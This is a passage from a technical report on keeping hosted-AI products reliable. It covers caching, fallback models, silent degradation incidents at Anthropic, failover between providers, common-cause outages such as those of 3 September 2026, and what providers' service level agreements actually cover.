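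Some caches mathematically limit their error rate, but the limit may not cover factual errors. vCache learns a separate threshold for each stored answer and keeps the error rate below a chosen level. *Many Steps into One* (2026) rebuilt vCache to count a stored answer as correct if the model would still give it. Between 62% and 92% of the reused answers were factually wrong, about the same as when the model answered directly.

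### What not to store

Some answers are never safe to reuse for other people or at other times. An answer that depends on someone's health, account or permissions should not be given to anyone else. An answer about the current state of something, such as whether a hospital bed is free or a payment went through, may be wrong a minute later. The meaning of a question like "Should I take it now?" depends on the messages before it, so its answer can't be safely reused in another conversation.

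Storing refusals and approvals is also risky. If a cache matches a harmless question to a dangerous one, it can return a refusal to someone who needs help. It can also match a would-be attacker's question to a safety researcher's and return the answer the model wrote for the researcher.

Caches work best for impersonal questions with stable answers, such as how to find a clinic or what to bring to an appointment. In a crisis chat, almost nothing a user writes falls into this group except a request for the telephone number.

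### Smaller models

A product can send its requests to a smaller model instead of reusing stored answers. The smaller model can come from the same provider or run on the product's own computers. A local model still works when the network fails. Using another company's model raises further problems, which the next section covers.

A smaller backup model writes new and usually fluent answers, so neither the user nor the product's monitors may notice the switch. But the developers wrote their instructions for the main model and tested the product with it. The smaller model may answer requests that the main one refused, call the wrong tool, or wrap its output in extra text that the product's software cannot read. Unreadable output at least causes a visible error, but an order for the wrong dose causes none if it is correctly formatted.

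Small losses of accuracy add up in long tasks. If mistakes are independent, an agent whose main model gets each step right 99% of the time would complete a 20-step job without a mistake 82% of the time. With a smaller model that gets each step right 97% of the time, that falls to 54%.

Vinay (2025) argues in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* that switching to weaker models lowers correctness without triggering alerts and that users notice before monitoring detects it, but does not measure the effect. The AuthGuard-R experiments give some idea of its size. Qwen2.5 7B, which is small enough to run locally, followed false instructions nearly four times as often as Claude Haiku 4.5. A robot tested with Haiku but switched to Qwen during an outage would therefore follow false instructions much more often than its developer expected. The experiments did not test such a switch, and other pairs of models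 may differ less.

Developers can reduce the risk by running all the product's tests on the fallback model too, including tests of what it should refuse. They can also limit the fallback model to reading data, as with an agent whose safety check is down.

### Fixed rules and reduced features

Many AI features replaced something simpler, such as a keyword search, a set of triage rules or a letter template. The site tianpan.co recommends keeping these older versions as fallbacks. Rules are a good choice for a small number of urgent cases because someone can read every scripted reply in advance.

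Keyword rules fail on wording nobody expected. A rule that looks for "chest pain" will miss a patient who writes that "an elephant is sitting on my chest". The danger is greatest if the product then replies that it found no urgent symptoms. The product should pass unmatched messages to a person or say that it could not assess them.

Turning a feature off can mislead people too. Suppose a prescribing program uses a hosted model to warn doctors about drug interactions. If the program keeps accepting prescriptions while the model is down, a doctor who sees no warning may assume the drugs are safe together. The program could prevent this by showing "interaction check unavailable" where the warnings normally appear.

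Work that can wait, such as summarizing old records, can go into a queue until the model is available again. tianpan.co calls a longer queue the cheapest fallback ever designed. A queue is less suitable for messages from patients, because they may think "We have received your message" means a nurse is reading it.

### Anthropic's faults in 2025

The product's developers choose these fallbacks and can at least test them. They have much less control over silent degradation, in which the provider's service reports success but its answers are worse or wrong.

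In August and September 2025, faults at Anthropic lowered the quality of some of Claude's answers for about a month. According to tianpan.co's summary of the company's postmortem, three overlapping infrastructure bugs intermittently affected Claude on different kinds of hardware. The API kept returning success codes, so ordinary health checks passed.

Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the notice on its status page, describes two bugs. One affected "a small percentage" of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, and its impact increased on 29 August. The other affected some requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 from 26 August to 5 September, and Anthropic later found that it had also affected Claude Opus 3. Willison (2025) noted that Anthropic had previously reported faults affecting Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours.

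Anthropic opened its public investigation in early September, about four weeks after the first bug appeared. It credited detailed user reports with helping it find the faults. The delay is much longer than the 4.2-day average Paul and Nandy found for silent failures, and a bug that affects few requests is probably harder to notice.

"A small percentage" of requests can still mean many wrong answers for a busy product. If 1% of requests were affected and half of those came back wrong, a service with 10,000 requests a day would give 50 extra wrong answers daily, and its developers could not have identified them from error codes.

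### Claude Code in 2026

A similar episode followed in March and April 2026, this time caused by changes to the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that affected its programming agent, Claude Code, its Agent SDK (a kit for building other agents) and its Cowork product. The API was unaffected, so the changes could have affected a product built with the SDK but not one that called the API directly.

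| Change | Intended benefit | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | Shorter delays | 4 March | 7 April |
| Old reasoning deleted after a break | Faster restarts | 26 March | 10 April |
| Instruction to write less | Shorter answers | 16 April | 20 April |

The first change was a deliberate trade-off. In Anthropic's tests, the lower setting performed slightly worse on most tasks but was much faster. Users disliked the result, and Anthropic called the change the wrong choice.

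The second change was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the software repeat the deletion on every later turn, so Claude kept working with little record of why it had made its earlier choices. As a result, Claude repeated itself and chose odd tools. The deletions also made the provider's cache of recent prompts useless, which probably used up customers' allowances faster.

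Code reviews and automated tests missed this bug, partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce internally, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause. The third change, an instruction to keep final answers under about 100 words, passed several weeks of testing. Broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

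Anthropic promised to have more staff use the public version, to test every change to its standing instructions on each model, and to introduce risky changes gradually. These steps should help, but the second bug shows that tests will miss some faults unless they resemble long, interrupted work. For example, an agent that manages a hospital ward's supplies might resume the same session every morning, which a five-minute test would not reproduce.

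### The same model from different providers

Anyone can download an open-weight model and offer it as a hosted service. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) examines such services from October to December 2025, using records from AI Ping, a Chinese service that routes requests to them. Of 29 providers, 23 offered the model DeepSeek-V3.1.

Prices were often close to the official ones, but speed and reliability varied. Some providers handled over a million calls and answered fewer than 0.3% of them slowly, while for others the share approached 5%. The study does not publish its definition of "slow", so these figures are useful only for comparing providers.

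Providers also differed in how much text the same model could process at once. This could matter a great deal to a clinic that sends long patient records, because a lower limit could cut off the page that lists an allergy.

The most worrying finding for a product's software is that some services returned misleading status codes. Some sent HTTP 200, the code for success, with an empty answer or an error message. Li and colleagues rated both problems "very high" in frequency but gave no counts. Other services reported their own faults as errors in the customer's request, which could stop a product from retrying when a retry would work.

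A circuit breaker that counts only error codes would stay closed through an outage of this kind. A product should therefore treat a response as successful only if it contains a complete answer in the expected format. This check will still not detect a plausible answer from an altered model. Li and colleagues note that a provider may compress a model to save memory, retrain it, or change its default settings while keeping its name. They did not measure how often this happens or how much it affects quality.

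Several of the researchers work for the company behind AI Ping, which benefits if customers believe that providers differ. This is a reason for caution about the researchers' reported savings from routing. Other developers can check the status codes more easily by sending their own requests.

### Test prompts with known answers

A product's developers can look for silent degradation by regularly sending the model questions whose correct answers they know. For a medical product, these could include a dose calculation, a request that the model should refuse, and a task that requires a particular tool.

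Rare faults need many tests. If a fault affects a share s of requests and makes a share d of those answers wrong, the chance that n independent tests all miss it is

(1 − sd)^n

Suppose again that 1% of requests are affected and half of those answers are wrong. The developers would need 598 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. That would take six hours at 100 tests an hour, but 30 days at 20 tests a day, which is as long as Anthropic's Sonnet 4 bug lasted.

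The calculation assumes the model normally passes every test. If it normally passes 90% and a fault lowers this to 87%, developers would need about 1,800 questions before the fault and 1,800 different ones after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Using the same questions both times reduces that number. Still, a small team is unlikely to detect a three-point drop quickly, so it should concentrate on the few mistakes that could injure someone.

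The tests must follow the same path as real requests, except that tests of the model should bypass the product's cache. Otherwise the cache will return correct stored answers and hide the fault. The cache needs separate tests with pairs such as the two amoxicillin questions. The developers should also test some long conversations and some that resume after a break.

Comparing two services requires a different method. Li and colleagues point to model equality testing, which collects many answers from each service and checks statistically whether they could come from the same model. The test can reveal a substitution without known answers, but it cannot show whether the new model is worse.

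Fixed test questions can miss errors that nobody thought to test for, so tianpan.co recommends also checking the quality of a sample of real answers. In a clinic, a nurse could review 20 answers a day, although this is slow.

### Telling users

Anthropic explained the three Claude Code changes on 23 April 2026, seven weeks after the first one. Fortune (2026) reported that some users had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers need a signal during an incident because otherwise they assume the problem is their own. It calls the whole seven weeks silent, which is slightly unfair, since Anthropic had explained the first change in a message inside the product.

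The main argument for telling users about a switch to a fallback is that they can then protect themselves. A nurse who knows that a smaller model wrote the draft can check the doses more carefully, and a programmer can postpone a risky change. A product can always detect when it has switched to its own fallback, so its developers have little excuse for hiding the switch.

Faults at the provider are harder to disclose. Anthropic wrote that the first complaints were hard to tell from normal variation in feedback. If a provider posted a warning after every cluster of complaints, many would be false alarms, and users would learn to ignore the warnings. It could instead announce that it is investigating, name the models involved, and withdraw the notice if it finds nothing. Some customers would switch to a fallback unnecessarily, but a hospital may prefer that to a month of unexplained errors.

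The wording should help people decide what to do, and "Some features may be affected" is too vague for that. A stored answer could appear with its date and the question it originally answered, so the second patient in the example would see "I have no penicillin allergy" above the advice and might realize it was for somebody else. Showing other people's questions would violate their privacy if the questions contained personal details, which is another reason not to store such questions.

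When a robot or an automated agent receives the response, the service has to mark the response itself as coming from a fallback, because a notice on a screen doesn't help. The receiving software also needs a rule for handling marked responses. For instance, a delivery robot could drive more slowly, and an agent that orders medicine could wait for a person to approve each order.

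## Switching to a second provider, and failures that strike both

Failover means switching requests from a failed service to another that can do the same job. For a product built on a hosted model, the backup may be a different company's model or the same model on another company's computers. This kind of backup can be as capable as the original, while a stored answer or a small model rarely is. But it helps only if the switch works and the two services do not fail at the same time.

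### How the switch works

Salesforce's *When LLMs Go Down, Ensure Your Agents Stay Up* describes a design in commercial use. Salesforce wrote it to promote Agentforce, its product that businesses use to build AI agents. Agentforce calls OpenAI's models and falls back on the same models on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service.

Software has to detect a fault before it can switch providers. When OpenAI returns a server error, or certain error codes that nominally indicate a problem with the request, Agentforce's gateway sends that one request to Azure. If at least 40% of requests to OpenAI fail within 60 seconds, a circuit breaker sends all requests straight to Azure. When an answer is merely slow, Agentforce sends a second copy of the request and uses whichever answer arrives first.

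A product needs both a circuit breaker and a way to switch single requests. In OpenAI's outage of June 2025, errors on the API peaked at about 25%, so a breaker with a 40% threshold would probably have stayed closed all day. Switching single requests would have covered that outage, with one failed call before each switch. Neither method detects a wrong answer that arrives with a success code.

Two of the codes that trigger Agentforce's switch, 401 and 403, usually mean the provider has rejected the customer's credentials. Switching keeps the product running, but someone should also get an alert. Otherwise an expired key could leave the product relying on its backup for weeks, with nothing to switch to if the backup fails.

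Next, the product needs a backup account with valid credentials, permission to handle the product's data and a high enough rate limit. The limit is easy to overlook, but failover causes the kind of sudden jump in traffic that providers restrict. The backup provider also has no cache of the product's recent prompts, so a product that relies on cached input to stay within its usual limit could exceed the new one within a minute.

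The gateway then translates the request, because providers expect the developer's instructions in different places and use different formats for describing tools, the functions that a model can ask the product to run. The gateway must also translate the answers, and Pandey and Singh found a bug that can corrupt them. When a model calls two tools at once, the calls arrive in fragments, each numbered to show which call it belongs to. If the gateway misnumbers the fragments, the product joins the two calls into one that it cannot read, even though every status code indicates success.

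The product must also keep its own copy of the conversation history, because a backup model receives only what the product sends it. Salesforce adjusts how many turns of a conversation it passes to the new model. Sending too few could be dangerous if a patient mentioned a penicillin allergy in the first message and the backup received only the last ten messages. A medical product could store such facts separately and include them in every request. An agent also needs to pass on a record of the actions it has already taken, or the backup may repeat them.

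Pandey and Singh also saw turns disappear from conversations in their stress tests. Two processes read the same history, each added a turn, and the second to save erased the other's turn. No error appeared, and they noticed only because the model stuck less closely to its assigned persona when traffic was heavy. A product that sends two copies of a slow request should therefore let only the copy whose response it uses change the history.

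Finally, the product has to switch back. Agentforce's breaker resets after 20 minutes if OpenAI has recovered, which stops the product from flipping between providers during a partial recovery. A fixed wait may be too short. On 23 July 2026, failed network maintenance at one of OpenAI's infrastructure providers disrupted traffic in one region from 7:44 a.m. Pacific time. Service recovered at 11:16, but the infrastructure provider's automatic defences against flooding attacks then caused a second wave of errors, and full recovery took until 2:26 p.m. A product that moved all its users back after the first recovery could have exposed them to errors again. It is safer to return a small share of traffic at first and let conversations in progress finish on the backup.

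### The arithmetic of a second provider

When a product needs several services at once, they are in series and their availabilities multiply. If a model is available 99.5% of the time and the network service in front of it 99.9%, the product gets

0.995 × 0.999 = 0.994, or 99.4%

When either of two services is enough, they are in parallel, and the product fails only if both are down. Two independent providers at 99.5% give

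1 − 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.999975, or 99.9975%

That would cut downtime from 3.6 hours a month to about one minute. Real providers are not fully independent, though, because one event can stop both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The beta-factor model, a standard tool for analysing backup equipment in industrial plants, assumes that a fraction β of each component's downtime comes from causes that stop both components together. If each is unavailable for a share U of the time, the pair is unavailable for

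βU + ((1 − β)U)²

The first term is the shared downtime, and the second is the chance that two separate faults coincide. With U = 0.005 and β = 0.1, the terms are 0.0005 and 0.00002, so availability is about 99.95%.

| Share of downtime with a common cause (β) | Availability of the pair | Downtime in a 30-day month |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.9975% | 1.1 minutes |
| 1% | 99.993% | 3.2 minutes |
| 10% | 99.95% | 22 minutes |
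| 25% | 99.87% | 55 minutes |
| 100% | 99.5% | 3.6 hours |

At 10%, shared causes account for 96% of the remaining downtime. Adding a third provider exposed to the same causes would therefore barely reduce it, but removing one shared dependency could reduce it a lot.

The formula also assumes that the switch is instant and always works. If the switch failed one time in ten, it would add nearly as much downtime as the shared causes do. Slow switching would add less. Chu and colleagues' data implies up to six incidents a month for a provider's API, so a one-minute delay before each switch would add at most six minutes of downtime a month.

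The gateway is in series with both providers, so when it fails, the product can reach neither. A gateway with 99.9% availability lowers the availability of the pair in the example from 99.95% to 99.85%. If the gateway's availability were below about 99.55%, the product would be available more often with one provider and no gateway.

Salesforce reports 99.99% availability for Agentforce. If OpenAI and Azure were each available 99.5% of the time, Agentforce could reach that figure only if shared causes made up no more than about 1.5% of each service's downtime, even with perfect switching between them. Salesforce does not explain how it measures availability or over what period, so outsiders cannot tell whether the two services are that independent.

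### The outages of 3 September 2026

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed for some users on the same Thursday morning. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three services to go down at once. The timeline draws on Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), CircleID, and copies of the providers' notices kept by Pulsetic, a monitoring service, in *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) and *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026).

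| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:23 | Errors begin on several Claude models |
| 13:30 | Grok's website, apps and API begin to fail |
| 14:43 | A routing error begins to block some ChatGPT and Codex users |
| 15:17 | OpenAI fixes the routing error |
| 15:25 | Only two Claude models still have raised error rates |
| 16:16 | Claude's errors end |
| 16:55 | OpenAI closes its incident |
| 17:07 | Grok has recovered |

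Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated that all three services were affected at once for 93 minutes, from the start of OpenAI's routing error to the end of Claude's errors. But OpenAI reported fixing the routing error after 34 minutes, and then had another period of raised error rates. The overlap was therefore at least 34 minutes, and whether the remaining time counts depends on how bad OpenAI's later errors were. OpenAI's incident was also the mildest. Pulsetic lists it as minor, with a peak of 11 user reports an hour, compared with 185 for Claude.

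The three companies gave different explanations. OpenAI blamed the routing error, and Anthropic blamed an "infrastructure issue". SpaceX, which owns Grok's developer, reported an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologized to its "impacted compute partners".

The apology matters because Anthropic is one of those partners. Willison (2026) quotes a SpaceX securities filing in which Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity at the Colossus and Colossus II data centres. Claude's errors began seven minutes before Grok's and affected only some models, as one would expect if only part of Claude ran in Memphis. The two outages therefore quite plausibly shared a cause, but neither company has confirmed this, and the apology did not name the partners. Google also has a computing deal with SpaceX, according to 凤凰网's *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (2026).

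OpenAI's failure looks more like a coincidence, since it began over an hour later and the company traced it to its own routing. People moving from Claude and Grok could have added to the load on ChatGPT, but nothing OpenAI has published suggests that they caused the failure. ITPro quotes Cloudflare denying any significant disruption that day, and Microsoft's public dashboard showed no broad fault at Azure. No one seems to have later confirmed a common cause for all three failures.

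The evidence that Gemini failed is weaker. Users reported slow or missing answers, but Google had not acknowledged an incident and its cloud status history showed none for Gemini that day. Ticong left Gemini out of the 93 minutes because the reported times were inconsistent, and Notebookcheck wrote that Gemini had stayed online. Some of the slowness might have come from people switching to Gemini.

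The morning of 3 September gives a rough check on the 10% used in the example. ChatGPT's reported uptime of 99.64% over 90 days amounts to 7.8 hours of downtime, and the overlap with Claude's outage that morning would be between 7% and 20% of that. But this is a single quarter, chosen because it contained a striking overlap, and the overlap could be a coincidence. If outages of ChatGPT and claude.ai were independent, they would overlap for about three minutes per quarter on average, which could mean one hour-long overlap every five years or so.

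Failover might have worked well that day for many downstream products. OpenAI's notices cover ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool, and none of these accounts lists its API as affected, so a product that normally called Claude could probably have switched to that API. It might also have been able to stay with Anthropic and switch to the smaller Sonnet or Haiku models, because Anthropic's list of affected models, which it called exhaustive, contained only versions of Mythos, Fable and Opus.

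### What two providers can share

The most likely shared dependency is computing capacity. Anthropic relies on infrastructure from Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as SpaceX, according to ITPro. A customer that buys one model from Anthropic and another from a cloud company may therefore depend on the same data centres for both. The July fault at OpenAI's infrastructure provider shows how a single region can fail for reasons unrelated to the model. A product whose two providers both served it from that region could have lost both. Developers can ask each provider which cloud companies and regions will handle their requests, although the answer may change as providers move work between them.

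Two providers could also fail together if they rely on the same content delivery network, which carries web traffic between users and a company's servers. Cloudflare's outage in November 2025, for example, could have made two providers that both relied on it unavailable at the same time.

Login systems can fail too. On 25 July 2026, an incompatible configuration update at OpenAI disrupted an internal service that supported authentication, and some users of ChatGPT, Codex and the API got errors during two periods. A second provider would have helped, because its logins are separate. It would not help if the product's own login system failed, or if the product kept both providers' keys in a single store and lost access to it.

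If a company pays both providers with the same card and the card expires, both may also stop serving it within days of each other, and neither status page would show a fault. The published incident reports contain no such case, but a company can easily prevent it by using a separate payment method for the backup.

The gateway is the dependency that developers most often add themselves. Pandey and Singh point out that its limits and retry rules are most likely to fail when a provider is already in trouble, because teams design and test them mainly for normal conditions. The LiteLLM counting bug, for example, locked customers out just when they needed to switch. A small emergency route that bypasses the gateway to call the backup would avoid this.

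Customers can also cause a shared failure by switching all at once. Suppose two equally large providers each run at 60% of capacity. If one fails and all its customers move to the other, the load there rises to 120% of capacity. The second provider would reach full capacity once two thirds of them had moved, and its answers would slow down well before that. With three such providers, each remaining provider would reach 90% if the customers split evenly between them.

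No published postmortem describes a hosted-model provider that failed because customers switched to it during a rival's outage. In the nearest case, a configuration change at OpenAI sent far more of ChatGPT's web traffic than intended to a small part of its capacity, and requests failed or timed out for about 40 minutes. Engineers ended the overload by moving the traffic back, which would not have been possible if it had come from a competitor that was down. Surges from a failed competitor should become more likely as automatic failover becomes more common, because software can move millions of requests within a minute. Products can reduce the risk by sending only urgent requests to the second provider and queueing the rest.

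### When the backup is a different model

Using a different company's model reduces the number of shared causes of failure, but the product may then behave in ways that nobody has tested. Smaller backup models carry the same risk, but even an equally capable one might refuse requests that the first model answered, or interpret an instruction such as "move the patient's appointment" differently. Salesforce avoids most of this problem by using the same model at both providers. However, a fault in that model would affect both, and the design is not evidence of how safely an agent can change models.

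Whether to accept a backup model's different behaviour depends on what happens if the product stops. Suppose a health chat service receives a million messages a month. Its main model gives a dangerous answer to one message in 10,000, and the backup does so four times as often. If an outage affects 0.5% of the messages, or 5,000, the backup would give dangerous answers to two of them. Without the backup, all 5,000 would go unanswered. Failover is the safer choice unless one dangerous answer does more than 2,500 times as much harm as an unanswered message. For a warehouse robot that can simply stop, an unanswered request does almost no harm, so waiting is usually better than switching.

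The usual reply to the objection is to test the backup in advance. Ticong suggests temporarily removing the main model from a workflow and checking that staff can complete the same task without asking for new access or rebuilding their prompts. A safety test should also switch models halfway through a conversation or job, because the backup will have to continue from text and half-finished plans that another model wrote. Developers have to repeat the tests whenever either model changes. They can keep the backup ready by constantly sending it 1% or 2% of low-risk traffic, which would reveal an expired key or a changed response format before an outage.

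Tests will miss some differences, so the product should also limit what the backup may do, for example by letting it read data but not change it. The product's own software should enforce these limits, because the backup model may not obey an instruction in the prompt. The limits also give attackers less reason to force a switch. Someone who knows that the backup is easier to deceive could flood the main account with requests until it reaches its rate limit, then send the real attack to the backup. This risk is plausible, but the accounts of failover from Salesforce and from Pandey and Singh describe no case of it.

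### A model on the product's own computers

A local model, which runs on the product's own computers, shares fewer dependencies with a hosted model than a second provider does. An open-weight model that a clinic keeps on its own server needs no internet connection, provider account or content delivery network. That independence can matter more than the server's reliability. If the clinic's internet connection is available 99.9% of the time and its hosted model 99.5%, adding a second hosted model over the same connection cannot raise total availability above 99.9%, but adding a local model could.

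| Setup | Availability | Downtime in a 30-day month |
|---|---|---|
| One hosted model | 99.4% | 4.3 hours |
| Two hosted models, 10% common cause | 99.85% | 66 minutes |
| One hosted model and a local server at 99% | 99.994% | 2.6 minutes |

The local server in this example fails twice as often as a hosted model, but the clinic loses far less time with it as the backup, because both hosted models depend on the clinic's internet connection. The calculation assumes that the local server fails independently of the other components. A power cut could stop both the server and the connection, so the server needs backup power for the figure to hold. A failure in the clinic's own software or its gateway can still stop everything.

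The main drawback is capacity. A provider spreads its hardware across many customers, but the clinic has to buy enough for its busiest hour and leave it idle most of the time. The clinic must also install updates and find someone who can repair the server at night. A model small enough to run on affordable hardware may have the weaknesses described earlier for small fallback models. The clinic could keep the cost down by reserving the local model for urgent messages, such as the 15 an hour in the nurses' example, and letting everything else wait.

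A product could also use the same open-weight model through a provider on normal days and on its own server during an outage. This would remove most of the difference in behaviour without adding a network that both copies depend on. The developers would still need to test both copies, because the provider's may differ from their own. The largest open-weight models need a cluster of GPUs, which a hospital group might be able to afford but a small charity could not, and which a single robot could not carry.

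## What providers promise, and what the law requires

A service level agreement (SLA) is a contract term that sets a level of service and the remedy if the provider misses it. Google, Microsoft and Amazon include one when they sell hosted models through their cloud services. OpenAI offers one to large customers who pay in advance, and Anthropic no longer sells a plan with an uptime target. The usual remedy is a service credit, a discount on a later bill.

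### Five providers' terms

The table draws on OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers*, Anthropic's *Service tiers*, Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement*, Microsoft (2025) and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023). Bedrock is Amazon's service for hosted models, and "5xx" means any HTTP server error code.

| Provider | Uptime figure | Who gets it | What counts as downtime | Throttled, slow or poor answers | Remedy |
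|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 99.9% | Enterprise customers who buy Scale Tier | Not published | Separate commitment on speed | Depends on the contract |
| Anthropic | None for new customers | Nobody new | Not defined | Not covered | None in the standard terms |
| Google Cloud | 99.5%, or 95% for some models | Users of Gemini on its Agent Platform | More than 5% of requests return 5xx for at least five minutes | Only slow ones, with reserved capacity | Credit of 10%, 25% or 50% |
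| Microsoft Azure | 99.9% | Standard-tier users of models that Microsoft itself sells | Average share of requests that return 5xx | Only slow ones, with reserved capacity | Credit of 10% or 25% |
| Amazon Bedrock | 99.9% in each region | All accounts | Average share of requests that return 500 | None count | Credit of 10%, 25% or 100% |

Anthropic calls the availability of its standard service "best-effort". It still has a 99.5% target for customers who already have a Priority Tier commitment, but that tier does not cover newer models such as Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

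Providers can also weaken their terms. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Online Inference Service Level Agreement (SLA)*, dated 19 May 2026, set 99.5% uptime for every model it covered. Six weeks later, Google Cloud lowered the figure to 95% for models it designates for "shorter availability", raising the downtime allowed in a 30-day month from 3.6 hours to 36. Microsoft commits not to change a customer's SLA during the first term of a subscription, and to give 90 days' notice of any change that makes it materially worse.

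### What counts as downtime

The same fault can entitle a customer to a credit from one company but not from another. The next table assumes that traffic is steady, the month has 30 days, and every failure returns code 500.

| What happens | Google Cloud | Azure and Bedrock |
|---|---|---|
| Every request fails for 3 hours | 99.58% uptime, no credit | 99.58% uptime, 10% credit |
| 6% of requests fail for 24 hours | 96.67% uptime, 25% credit | 99.8% uptime, 10% credit |
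| 4% of requests fail all month | 100% uptime, no credit | 96% uptime, 25% credit |
| 5% of answers are dangerously wrong all month | 100% uptime, no credit | 100% uptime, no credit |

Google Cloud counts the service as down while more than 5% of requests fail and as up otherwise. It also ignores any outage shorter than five minutes. A service that went down for four minutes every hour would therefore have 100% uptime under the contract, although a robot relying on it would get no answers for 6.7% of the month.

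None of the three cloud companies counts wrong answers as errors, because the server returns a success code with them. Faults like the ones that affected Claude for a month in 2025 would therefore not change their uptime figures. The companies also do not count requests refused because a customer exceeded its own rate limit. Google and Microsoft count a 503 error from an overloaded server, but AWS defines an error as a request that returns "a 500 error code", which would exclude a 503 if read literally.

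AWS also excludes downtime caused by "underlying software that leads to repeated model crashes or an inoperable model". Engine crashes and exhausted memory were among the most common faults in the Microsoft incidents described earlier, so this exclusion could cover many outages. It is unclear from the agreement how AWS applies it.

A customer that switches providers during an outage may also end up with less evidence of it, because Microsoft and AWS both count a period in which the customer sends no requests as fully available. If a product sends all its traffic to another provider for three hours, those hours count as uptime for the original provider. A circuit breaker that keeps sending test calls avoids this, because the failed calls lower the measured availability.

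### What a service credit is worth

Suppose the medical advice service from the staffing example uses a model on Bedrock. The model answers 240 messages an hour, or about 172,000 a month, and at two cents each the monthly bill comes to about $3,450. The model then goes down for three hours. Under the AWS agreement, the calculation is

uptime = 1 − 3/720 = 99.58%

credit = 10% × $3,450 = $345

Clearing the resulting backlog of 690 messages takes 69 hours of nursing, or $4,140 if a nurse costs $60 an hour. The credit covers about 8% of that. It pays nothing for patients who went elsewhere or became sicker while they waited.

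A longer outage widens the gap. AWS credits the whole bill if uptime falls below 95%, which takes more than 36 hours of complete failure. By then the backlog would be over 8,000 messages. Clearing it would cost about $50,000, and the credit would be roughly $3,300. In reality many patients would give up before then, which would lower the service's costs without reducing the harm.

Credits are the customer's only remedy for poor availability under the standard SLAs of all three cloud companies. Microsoft states that the credits do not compensate for lost revenue, operating costs or indirect losses to the customer's own users.

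Customers also have to claim the money themselves. Google Cloud gives them 30 days and requires log files that show each period of downtime. Microsoft gives Azure customers 60 days, and AWS gives its customers until the end of the second billing cycle after the incident. According to Redress Compliance, a consultancy that negotiates software contracts, an Azure claim is likely to fail if the customer did not open a support case during the outage. A small clinic might reasonably decide not to file a claim for $345.

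Customers who buy directly from a model company face general limits on liability. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cap most claims at the fees paid in the previous 12 months. They also exclude lost profits and the cost of substitute services, so a customer who paid a second provider during an outage could not recover that expense. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement used the same 12-month cap, with exceptions that include gross negligence. A later version still had no warranty that the service would meet a customer's requirements, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms.

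These caps apply between the provider and its customer. An injured patient has normally signed neither contract and could have a separate claim under local law. The medical service might then owe the patient far more than it could recover from the provider.

### Reserved capacity and priority

Customers can pay to reduce the risk of delay when a provider is overloaded. They can reserve capacity by buying a fixed number of tokens per minute in advance, or use a priority tier, where they pay more per token and the provider favours their requests. Neither option helps much if the model itself has failed.

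OpenAI's reserved option, Scale Tier, comes in units with a minimum term of 30 days. In July 2026, OpenAI charged $300 a day for a unit of GPT-5.4 with 50,000 tokens a minute, so the smallest purchase cost $9,000. Each output token uses as much of the allowance as six input tokens. A medical message with 1,000 input tokens and a 500-token answer would use 4,000 tokens of the allowance, so one unit could handle 12 such messages a minute. The advice service averages four a minute, so it would leave two thirds of the unit idle but have room for a sudden rise in messages.

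AWS's *Amazon Bedrock introduces Reserved Service tier* (2025) describes a similar option with terms of one or three months. Requests above the reserved amount overflow to the ordinary service, so they lose their priority when traffic is highest. Amazon "targets" 99.5% uptime for this tier, lower than the 99.9% in Bedrock's general SLA. A target that carries no credit gives the customer no claim if the company misses it.

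OpenAI's priority option is called Fast mode. According to OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ*, some requests may drop to standard processing if performance is already poor and a customer's traffic grows too quickly. Each response shows which tier handled the request, so a product can detect the change. But an emergency service could lose its priority just when its traffic jumps.

### Promises about speed

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI make some commitments about latency (the delay before and during an answer), but only for particular customers or models.

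Google Cloud's speed guarantee covers three Gemini 2.5 models, which are well behind its latest. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median answer in each five-minute period should arrive at 60 tokens a second or faster, and Google owes a credit if it misses this in more than 1% of periods. Microsoft measures the average speed in each minute and also allows misses in 1% of them. OpenAI lists a target of more than 50 tokens a second for GPT-5.5 on Scale Tier, but gives no latency SLA for GPT-6 Astra in Fast mode.

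These commitments are poorly suited to safety because of how the companies define them. Google and Microsoft start measuring at the first token of the answer, so time in a queue does not count. A request could wait 20 seconds, then stream quickly and still meet the target. Nearly half the requests in a period could also be slow without lowering the median. The 1% allowance adds up to 7.2 hours a month.

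None of these contracts guarantees an answer within 0.83 seconds, the limit for the robot in the earlier example when it moves at 2 metres per second. The robot's developer would have to measure the total delay at the robot.

Being able to measure a provider's performance matters to ordinary customers too. In *OpenAI "Priority" Tier SLA*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer asked how to check the latency promise. An OpenAI employee replied that the promise depended on the type of contract and usually applied to larger customers, and that a dashboard was coming.

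### Restrictions on high-risk uses

Some providers forbid the uses in which an outage would be most dangerous, or require human review for them. OpenAI's usage policies from October 2025 (copy kept by Practice Source) bar customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas "without human review". These areas include medicine, critical infrastructure, essential government services and safety components of products.

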